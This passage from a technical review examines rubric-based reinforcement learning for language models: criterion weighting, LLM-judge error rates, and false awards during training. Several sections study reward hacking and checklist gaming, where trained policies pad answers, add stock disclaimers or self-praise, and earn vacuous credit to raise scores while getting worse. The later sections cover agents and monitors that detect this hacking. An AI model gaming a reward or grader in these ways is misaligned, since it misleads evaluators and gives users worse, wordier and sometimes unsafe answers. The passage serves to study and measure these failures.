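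### Checking the weights against importance

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose two checks on weights that don't require training a model. Both begin with a panel of five experts who vote on whether each criterion is essential to the task. If $n$ of the $N$ experts vote yes, the criterion's *content validity ratio* is

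$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

which runs from −1 if nobody considers it essential to +1 if everybody does. The first check, *ordering calibration*, is the rank correlation between the sizes of the weights and these ratios. It is positive if the criteria with more votes tend to have larger weights, and negative if they tend to have smaller ones.

Aich and colleagues applied this to 60 rubrics that human experts had written for office and command-line tasks. In 12 of them, every criterion got the same ratio, so no correlation could be computed. Across the other 48, the correlation averaged only 0.195. It was negative for 10 of those, which the paper describes as weighted backwards.

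That description is too strong, because the panel is GPT-5.5 playing five experts. The result shows that GPT-5.5 and the human authors often disagree about what matters, but not who is right. The votes also don't measure how important something is. All five experts might call both a correct dose and a correct patient name essential, although a wrong dose would usually deserve a larger penalty.

The second check, *failure score retention*, asks how much of the score an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and doing everything else right. A criterion is core if more than half the panel calls it essential. With $C$ as the set of core criteria,

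$$\text{FSR} = \max_{i \in C}\left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right)$$

The maximum comes from the core criterion whose failure loses the fewest points. Suppose the panel endorses only the two Essential criteria in the acidosis rubric. GPT-4o's weights are 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1, and their absolute values add up to 23. Retention is 1 − 5/23, or 0.78, so an answer whose only fault is the wrong dose keeps 78% of the score. With the fixed numbers for each label, retention is 1 − 1.0/5.3, or 0.81, and with equal weights it is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86.

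The fixed numbers do worse than GPT-4o's points on this measure, even though they ranked the two acidosis answers correctly. This is possible because retention is calculated for an answer that fails only one criterion, while the overdose answer fails several. Retention also rises with the length of the rubric. The 60 human-written rubrics averaged 0.95, but a rubric with 30 equal criteria would have a retention of 0.97 even if every criterion were core and well chosen. High retention can therefore result from poor weights or just from a long rubric.

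### When a different weighting would change the update

High retention isn't necessarily a problem in training, because a criterion's weight cancels out when the answers in a group differ on nothing else, as with the boric acid pitfall. If 16 answers differ only on the dose and 12 get it right, each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73, even if it keeps 95% of its score.

When answers differ on several criteria, the weights matter, but often only a little. If one answer meets every criterion that another meets and at least one more, it scores higher under any positive weights. Different weights then change the size of the advantages but not which answer ranks higher.

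The weights affect how two answers rank only when each answer meets a criterion that the other fails. In the acidosis example, one answer has the right dose, while the other has the formula and the patient's readings. In the France example, one answer is better on facts and the other on style. Weights therefore probably matter most with long rubrics, where many small or overlapping criteria can together outweigh an important one. They should matter less when the better answers in a group are better in nearly every respect, which may be why several of the comparisons found so little difference.

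A developer can check how much the weights matter before choosing a complicated weighting method. Once the judge has given its verdicts on a sample of groups, the developer can recalculate the scores with different weights without calling the judge again. The developer can then count how many pairs of answers switch order between equal weights and the proposed ones, and ask an expert which answer is better in some of those pairs. If hardly any pairs switch, better criteria or a better judge would probably help more than better weights.

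## How reliably can a judge tell whether a criterion is met?

Good criteria and sensible weights don't help if the judge's verdicts are wrong. Negative criteria, which describe errors, are awkward to judge because the correct verdict is "yes" when the answer contains the error.

### When "yes" means a bad answer

The HealthBench and *LexRubric* prompts deal with this by telling the judge to report only whether the described behaviour occurs, while Baichuan-M2 has a separate prompt for negative criteria. An instruction that makes a judge strict about required content can still make it lenient about errors. *LexRubric* tells the judge to return false if matching the answer to the criterion takes several steps of inference. This withholds credit from vague answers on positive criteria, but it also lets answers avoid penalties on negative criteria when they imply an error without stating it.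 For example, one *LexRubric* criterion penalizes ranking a repairer's lien (the right to keep a car until the owner pays for the repair) below a mortgage. An answer might escape the penalty if it only implies this ranking, through a worked example in which the mortgage lender is paid first.

Judges also make mistakes on avoidance criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of a real case. A coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and cites the rule. One criterion requires the assistant to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge marked it as met because the assistant had kept the key secret, but it was not met, because the assistant had cited the rule.

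The available accuracy figures don't show whether judges make more mistakes on negative criteria than on positive ones. In *LexRubric*, three legal experts checked the judge on 50 questions and agreed with 79.36% of its verdicts on average, but this figure combines positive and negative criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with human experts on positive criteria only.

A judge's accuracy on positive criteria is a poor predictor of its accuracy on negative ones. The weakest judges usually err by marking positive criteria as met when they aren't. Such a judge may be biased toward marking any criterion as met, or it may be too lenient toward the answer. On negative criteria, the first bias would lead it to penalize errors the answer doesn't contain, and leniency would lead it to miss real errors. A developer could distinguish the two by testing the same error in both wordings, such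 as "claims that an overdose makes people ill at once" and "avoids claiming that an overdose makes people ill at once." Marking both as met would suggest a bias toward "met." If the answer does contain the error, marking only the "avoids" version as met would suggest leniency.

### How often judges are wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had candidate judges grade Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table gives false awards and missed awards as percentages of all verdicts.

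| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False awards, medicine | False awards, science | Missed awards, medicine | Missed awards, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

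On a medical rubric with 30 criteria, GPT-4o-mini would get about five verdicts wrong per answer, and GPT-OSS-120B between two and three.

The panel can be wrong too, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models' judgments with about 3,200 expert labels in each field. GPT-OSS-120B had a macro F1 of 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the panel's members. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, had 76.3 and 74.5, only 4 to 6 points lower. The expert labels came from different prompts and rubrics, with answers written by GPT-4 models.

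Peng and colleagues collected human labels for 2,458 pairs of outputs and criteria. They report balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50. The best judge on research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 94.7. The best on records of coding sessions, which averaged 49,400 tokens, was GPT-5.4 with 89.4. Human annotators scored 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on coding against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.9 on reports but only 77.1 on coding. These scores are probably a little higher than they would be in practice, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria.

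Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Different models tend to make different mistakes, and the errors of the three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding. A panel of different models should therefore correct more errors than repeated votes from one model.

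Putting several criteria in one call saves money, but every judge tested was less accurate on the coding records with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 points. The effect on research reports was small and mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues, who put the whole rubric in one call, found that grading each medical criterion separately changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

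### False awards during training

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can overstate its reliability in training, because the policy keeps moving towards answers that the judge rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore measured how many of the policy's *new* awards were false. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and tested it on 300 prompts per field every 25 steps. Let $N_k = 1$ if the training judge marks criterion $k$ as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_k = 1$ if all three panel members say the criterion is not met. The *exploitation rate* is

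$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

summed over all criteria and prompts. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. If the whole panel rejects the first award and only one member rejects the second, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
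|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. Both started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

These rates are much higher than the false-award figures in the first table because they count only new awards. Suppose 2,000 criteria had no credit at the last checkpoint, and the policy has since learned to meet 100 of them. The judge correctly credits 90 of those and wrongly credits 5% of the other 1,900, which is 95 criteria. It is right about almost 95% of the criteria, but 95 of its 185 new awards, or 51%, are false.

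The rate can also rise without the policy getting better at fooling the judge. If the policy later meets only 20 new criteria between checkpoints and the judge still makes 95 false awards, the rate rises to about 84%. Some of the increase from 39% to 65% could therefore come from real improvement slowing down.

HealthBench scores give stronger evidence that a weak judge harms training. GPT-4.1 graded both medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. These figures imply a starting score of about 0.23, so training with the weaker judge still produced a little over half as much final improvement as training with the stronger one. Each configuration had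 only one run.

### What the false awards have in common

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 false awards from the four training runs. They fell into three groups of similar size, illustrated here with made-up examples about the paracetamol question:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things, and the judge accepts some of them. An answer gives the four-hour wait but not the daily limit, and gets credit for both.
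- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers a claim or explanation that the answer leaves out. "Be careful with more tablets" gets credit for a warning about liver damage.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea or a mention of the topic. Advice to check the packet gets credit for stating the limit of eight tablets.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many false awards as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind of mistake was nearly the same with both judges and hardly changed during training. A better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should prevent some mistakes in the first group, but it adds items to the rubric and may change how much the content counts.

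### Credit for content that isn't there

Fan and Yoon studied *vacuous credit*, which a judge gives when the required information or action is completely absent from the answer. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The criterion requires a question about where the patient lives. The answer contains only a statement that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

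One experiment measured how much credit depends on the required content. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each of 1,000 answers. The first removed everything that satisfied a chosen criterion but kept the general statements around it. The second, a control, removed general statements and kept the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit for a criterion it had credited in the original answer.

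| Judge | Required content removed | General statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the content a criterion required lowered GPT-4o-mini's award rate by only 11 percentage points more than removing filler did. The test depends on GPT-5.5 deleting all the relevant content. It may also include mistaken awards, where the original answer had no required content to remove.

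These figures are consistent with GPT-4o-mini's 83% agreement with the panel on ordinary medical answers, where many criteria are easy to reject because the answer never mentions the subject. The edited answers are harder to judge because they discuss the right subject and lack only the essential part. Training with a judge that accepts such answers may make them more common.

Wrongly awarding points for a single criterion can reverse the update for the answer that receives them. Suppose the stent rubric gives 5 points for asking where the patient lives, 3 for giving a typical check-up schedule and 2 for listing symptoms that need an earlier visit. The policy writes four answers, and the judge's only mistake is to give the third answer the 5 points for asking where the patient lives when it didn't ask.

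| Answer | Correct score | Correct advantage | Score with the false award | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the location, lists symptoms | 0.7 | +1.43 | 0.7 | +0.90 |
| Gives a schedule, lists symptoms | 0.5 | +0.39 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Says guidelines differ, lists symptoms | 0.2 | −1.17 | 0.7 | +0.90 |
| Gives a schedule only | 0.3 | −0.65 | 0.3 | −1.51 |

The false award moves the vague answer from worst in the group to joint best. It also raises the group's average from 0.425 to 0.55. As a result, training now discourages the second answer, which it should have encouraged, even though the judge graded that answer correctly.

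Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, asks the judge for three scores on each criterion instead of one verdict. *Satisfaction* measures whether the answer correctly meets the requirement, *coverage* whether the required information or action is present, and *support* whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. Only the lowest score counts:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

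If the judge gives the vague stent answer 1 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage, the answer earns no points. An answer that states the wrong number would cover the criterion but not satisfy it. For a negative criterion, MetaRubric scores how well the answer avoids the error, so a low score on any of the three triggers the penalty. This should catch more errors but could also produce more false penalties.

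Two further checks cover the whole answer. The first caps the rubric score at a separate rating of how well the evidence supports all of the answer's claims, including those the rubric doesn't mention. The second, used on HealthBench and the dental X-ray tasks, doesn't depend on the judge. A small reader model answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, and its accuracy adds to the reward.

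Removing the three-part score and the cap on unsupported claims lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench Hard accuracy score by 1.22 points and a related model's score on dental X-rays by 2.59. Each result comes from one training run, and neither measures how many false awards the checks prevented. The same judge scores all three parts in one call, so a misreading could affect all of them.

### The case for cheap judges

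Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues argue in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) that training tolerates many of these mistakes. They screened 52 models as judges and used 12 to train Qwen3 policies of up to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench and *PRBench*. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded the trained policies. The table shows some of the HealthBench results and each judge's agreement with these three reference models on hard tasks.

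| Training judge | Agreement | 8B policy, hard tasks | 1.7B policy, hard tasks | 1.7B policy, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

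With the 8B policy, a judge that agreed with the references only 65% of the time still produced most of the available improvement on hard tasks. Gemma 4 26B did as well there as any other judge and cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 under the grading settings used for evaluation. Across both benchmarks, Gemma produced 95% of the best judge's improvement. However, Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results, and they didn't train a policy with any of the three reference models.

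The smallest policy's results are much less encouraging. On the mixed tasks, training improved its score with only 3 of the 11 judges that have results. With LFM2 24B as the judge, its average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one. The policy also collapsed under Qwen3 8B, even though that judge agreed with the references 77% of the time. Plesner and colleagues couldn't explain that collapse. They caution that judges are not interchangeable, which is a weaker claim than their title makes.

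### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that cheap judges are inaccurate. GPT-OSS-120B is the *strong* judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but it cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 in Plesner and colleagues' screening, with the same grading settings for both. Gemma 4 31B agreed with the reference models 85% of the time, while the reference models agreed with each other on 84% to 91% of criteria in a similar sample. These cheap judges may be nearly as good as the reference models, so successful training with them doesn't show that training works with an inaccurate judge.

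Plesner and colleagues also trained for less time. Their HealthBench runs lasted about 100 steps of 120 prompts each, while Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run lasted about 475 steps of roughly 130 prompts. In the medical run, the policy trained with the weak judge didn't start getting worse on HealthBench until after step 200, so stopping at step 100 would have shown only improvement.

Plesner and colleagues mainly ask how good the final policy is, while Mahmoud and colleagues ask whether the reward still tracks quality. A policy can improve overall even when many of its new awards are false, as happened in the weak-judge run on HealthBench. Similarly, Fan and Yoon's baseline, ordinary GRPO, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy score on HealthBench Hard from 4.24 to 7.15 despite the vacuous credit they found. All three papers rely heavily on rubric scores to measure improvement, so their results can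 miss a decline in quality that the rubric doesn't cover. Such a decline can happen even with a strong judge.

The most important difference may be between random and predictable mistakes. Let $m = 1$ if an answer $y$ truly meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. If the judge recognizes a met criterion with probability $h$, and gives a false award with probability $f(y)$, the expected verdict is

$$h\,m + f(y)\,(1-m)$$

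If $f$ is the same for every answer and smaller than $h$, the judge's mistakes make the reward signal weaker and noisier, but the policy can still raise its expected reward only by meeting the criterion. If $f$ is higher for answers with a confident tone or a certain phrase, the policy can also raise its expected reward by using that tone or phrase.

There is some evidence that random errors do little harm. Plesner and colleagues cite their earlier experiment on coding problems, in which they randomly corrupted unit test results. Even when 20% of the results were wrong, the policy's late-training score stayed within about one point of the score with correct results. The false awards that Mahmoud and colleagues classified are less random, since they fall into a few recurring patterns that an answer's wording could trigger.

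### Judges with a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested predictable mistakes by adding a known bias to the reward. In their system, CHERRL, one judge gives an ordinary rubric score. Another checks for an irrelevant feature, such as a particular word or praise for the answer itself, and returns 1 if it is present. The training reward is

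$$r = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is the second judge's verdict and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the policy starts earning the bonus instead of improving its answers.

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with four biases on each. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table shows when the hacking began and the trained policy's score on HealthBench or on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following.

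| Training data | Added bias | Hacking begins at step | Final score | Score without the bias | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 | 42.8 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 | 42.8 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 | 42.8 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
| VerInstruct | A set format | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
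| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 31.7 |

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage on both datasets. In four of the six runs, hacking began after step 100, so a run as short as Plesner and colleagues' could have ended before it started. However, steps in the two set-ups aren't strictly comparable.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tends to appear in good answers. They divided the odds of seeing the feature in successful answers from the first 60 steps by the odds in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was about 1 for the biases that the policy exploited early and between 0.5 and 0.6 for self-praise. This is plausible because training on good answers also reinforces features that come with them. But the evidence comes from only six runs, and the two without hacking may have been too short for it to appear.

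A bonus of 0.5 for one phrase is probably much larger than most biases in a real judge. Hacking appeared in the same order when Wang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 1.0, but even 0.3 is large. The experiment shows that a consistent bias can cause reward hacking, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary judges have a bias strong enough to cause it.

A developer who can't see the clean score needs another way to detect hacking. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each run, without revealing the bias. The best version of the agent compared early and late answers. It detected hacking in all six runs and placed the start of the hacking an average of 20 steps from the reference point. Two simpler monitors that examined individual steps each missed hacking in three of the six runs.

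Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check that doesn't use a judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less likely the same policy is to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training.

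## Do trained models game a checklist that is judged correctly?

Even with a perfect judge, training can make answers worse, because the reward measures only what the rubric lists. In several experiments, answers were longer and met more criteria after training, but judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. The effect is strongest in medicine, and researchers disagree about its cause.

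### Why adding text pays

Take a finished answer and add one more passage. Let $p$ be the chance that the passage earns a credit of $w_+$ points that the answer didn't already have. Let $q$ be the chance that it triggers a listed penalty of $w_-$ points. The expected change in the raw score is

$$\Delta = p\,w_+ - q\,w_-$$

If including a passage raises the expected score, training will on average favour answers with the passage over otherwise identical answers without it. A passage with a 30% chance of earning 5 points and a 10% chance of losing 8 adds an average of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 points. It would lower the expected score only if the chance of the penalty rose above 18.75%. If the rubric doesn't list the error, there is no deduction, and the passage adds an average of 1.5 points however dangerous the mistake is.

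Yes-or-no verdicts further increase the incentive to pad, because each penalty applies only once. After an answer has lost 2 points for being "overly verbose", adding another thousand words loses no more points under that criterion. Each credit can also be earned only once, but a rubric with 30 credits usually leaves plenty still to earn.

The sum also ignores how hard each point is to earn. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a correct triage decision (how urgently a patient needs care) can earn as many points as a reminder to stay hydrated. Triage takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, but the model can add the reminder to almost any answer.

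This incentive is visible even without training. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, two models answered 406 clinical questions in concise, default and detailed versions. The median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,520 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' rubric scores rose with length, even though the benchmark gives a zero for any safety-critical error.

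However, extra length raises a score only if the added text contains something on the list. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compares three sets of answers averaging about 230 characters with three averaging about 520. Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.60 for each of six judges. But the long sets averaged 0.868 overall, while the short sets averaged 0.875.

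### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for checklist gaming in the medical model they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, their strong judge. Their panel of three stronger models compared its final answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

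Mistakes by the training judge can't explain this result, since the panel agreed that the trained model did better on the rubric. With ties excluded, the trained model scored higher on the rubric but lost the rubric-free comparison to the untrained model on 304 of 432 prompts. The opposite happened on only 8.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The last column gives the changes when the same two models answered HealthBench questions.

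| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Judge errors increase the loss in overall quality. Training with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, more than doubled that loss in medicine and made it about five times as large in science. But even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

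The size of the preference depends partly on what the judges are told. In the rubric-free prompt, they are told to count false claims and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it specifically penalizes the kind of answer that rubric training tends to produce.

Ryu and colleagues used the same prompt, and their results show how much the wording can matter. A policy trained with one variant of their reward won 20.7% of medical comparisons under this prompt and 88.6% under another. They didn't test the ordinary coverage reward under the second prompt, so it's unclear how much better it would have done there. The ratings for single dimensions are probably more trustworthy than the overall preference, because all three judges agreed on the direction of the main changes.

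Coverage and win rate diverged even more in Ryu and colleagues' medical run with the ordinary coverage reward. They used the same base model and rubric source as Mahmoud and colleagues but a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, yet the trained model won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained one. Its win rates were 7.1% on HealthBench, 38.6% on science prompts and 16.1% on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions.

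*Precision*, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct, fell from 46.6% to 25.5% in medicine, while the average answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. If necessary and unnecessary sentences are about equally long, the useful text roughly doubled, from about 1,100 to 2,300 characters, while the rest grew fivefold, from about 1,300 to 6,900. The policy learned to provide more of the content the rubrics required, but readers had to find it among far more text that was unnecessary or wrong.

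### Where the points are

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics asked for too much content and penalized too few errors. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by type. The table shows each type's share of the total weight and how often answers satisfied criteria of that type before and after training with the strong judge.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before | After |
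|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
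| Makes no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither group.

With this split, the policy could lose only a few points by adding unwanted content. The 14.9-point rise on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points to the total score out of 100, while the 2-point fall on absence-based criteria subtracted about 0.2. If the policy had failed every absence-based criterion after training, it would have lost only 4.4 points, and its total score would still have risen by 9 points.

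Scores improved the most on the criteria for disclaimers, which supplied about a fifth of the total gain from a twelfth of the weight. A stock sentence about seeing a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Criteria for specific facts supplied nearly half of the gain, so much of the improvement came from real content.

False claims increased too. Among answers to the same prompt from different points in training, those that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was essentially uncorrelated with the number of criteria satisfied (−0.01). This suggests that errors increased mainly because the policy made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false.

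HealthBench's rubrics put more weight on errors, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. The trained policy's satisfaction rate rose from 40.6% to 49.3% on the presence-based criteria and slipped from 71.2% to 70.9% on the absence-based ones. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller decline in quality on HealthBench to this better balance, but the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the rubric-free judges didn't see them. A simpler explanation is that the policy padded its answers less on these questions, where they became 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the original prompts.

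The classification doesn't show that the imbalance caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, ran each configuration once, and didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance. Their training rubrics also had no negative weights, so these runs can't show what larger or better penalties would have done.

### Coverage against appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* finds the same kind of conflict using two sets of criteria written by physicians. Its *coverage* score uses HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, and its *appropriateness* score uses the consensus criteria on general conduct. Training used *RubricHub*'s medical rubrics with a weighted sum and did not include either set of physician-written criteria.

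Over three training runs with Qwen3-4B, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

One HealthBench user wrote only, "My baby has a fever." The trained 4B policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. Under one, an emergency referral shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. Under the other, the answer must either ask for the missing details or give advice for each likely situation. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

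The direction of the change seems reliable, but its size depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores above. When the judge was a model from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points and coverage rose by 17.7. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with each other (0.62 versus 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

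Judge errors probably contribute to the problem here too. Before training, 27.5% of all the consensus criteria checked were passed by the model from the training judge's family but failed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training, that share was about 45%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is therefore weaker evidence about what happens when the judge is right than Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison is.

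The decline also starts early. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved the policy every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. Damage from judge errors can take longer to appear. In a medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a stronger judge's score rose until about step 240, then fell. Stopping early may therefore avoid much of the damage from a weak judge without preventing the loss of appropriateness.

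### Editing answers before any training

If the reward favours padding, it should do so even before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion requested | +22.7 |
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
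| Meet part of a criterion | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Paraphrasing shouldn't affect the score, so changes of about a point are probably noise. Deleting the key advice and naming one extra item would together raise the reward by about 6 points, if the effects are additive. A needless test loses no points because the rubrics have no item against it.

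Deleting the key advice lowered scores only slightly, partly because one criterion among about 30 is worth only about 3 points out of 100. Some answers may also have repeated the advice elsewhere or already failed the relevant criterion before the deletion.

The first two rows are harder to interpret. Under a correctly judged rubric, material that meets none of the criteria earns no points, so the added material must either have met some by accident or misled the judge. Naming an item might meet a criterion that only requires a mention, or it might earn credit that a stricter judge would refuse. The edits show that this combination of rubrics and judge rewards padding, but not how much of the effect comes from each.

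### Is it only the length?

The trained answers were about four times as long as the untrained ones, so the model may be gaming the checklist by writing more. The paper tests this by halving the maximum response length during training. It also tests a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving far from the untrained model's probabilities. A larger coefficient, $\beta$, strengthens the penalty.

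| Qwen3-4B policy | Characters per answer | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Half the length limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.005 | 12,700 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 12,300 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |

With the lower limit, answers were 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate, and the paper concludes that length is not the cause. This conclusion is too strong, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the only trained policy in the table with answers of about the original length kept most of its appropriateness. Perhaps appropriateness falls mostly as answers grow from 4,000 to 7,000 characters, and further padding makes little difference.

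Length isn't the whole cause, so the content of the answers must matter too. Better evidence for this comes from a policy trained with a judge that used the same list of criteria but gave each answer a single overall score. That policy wrote 10,700 characters per answer but reached an appropriateness of 36.7.

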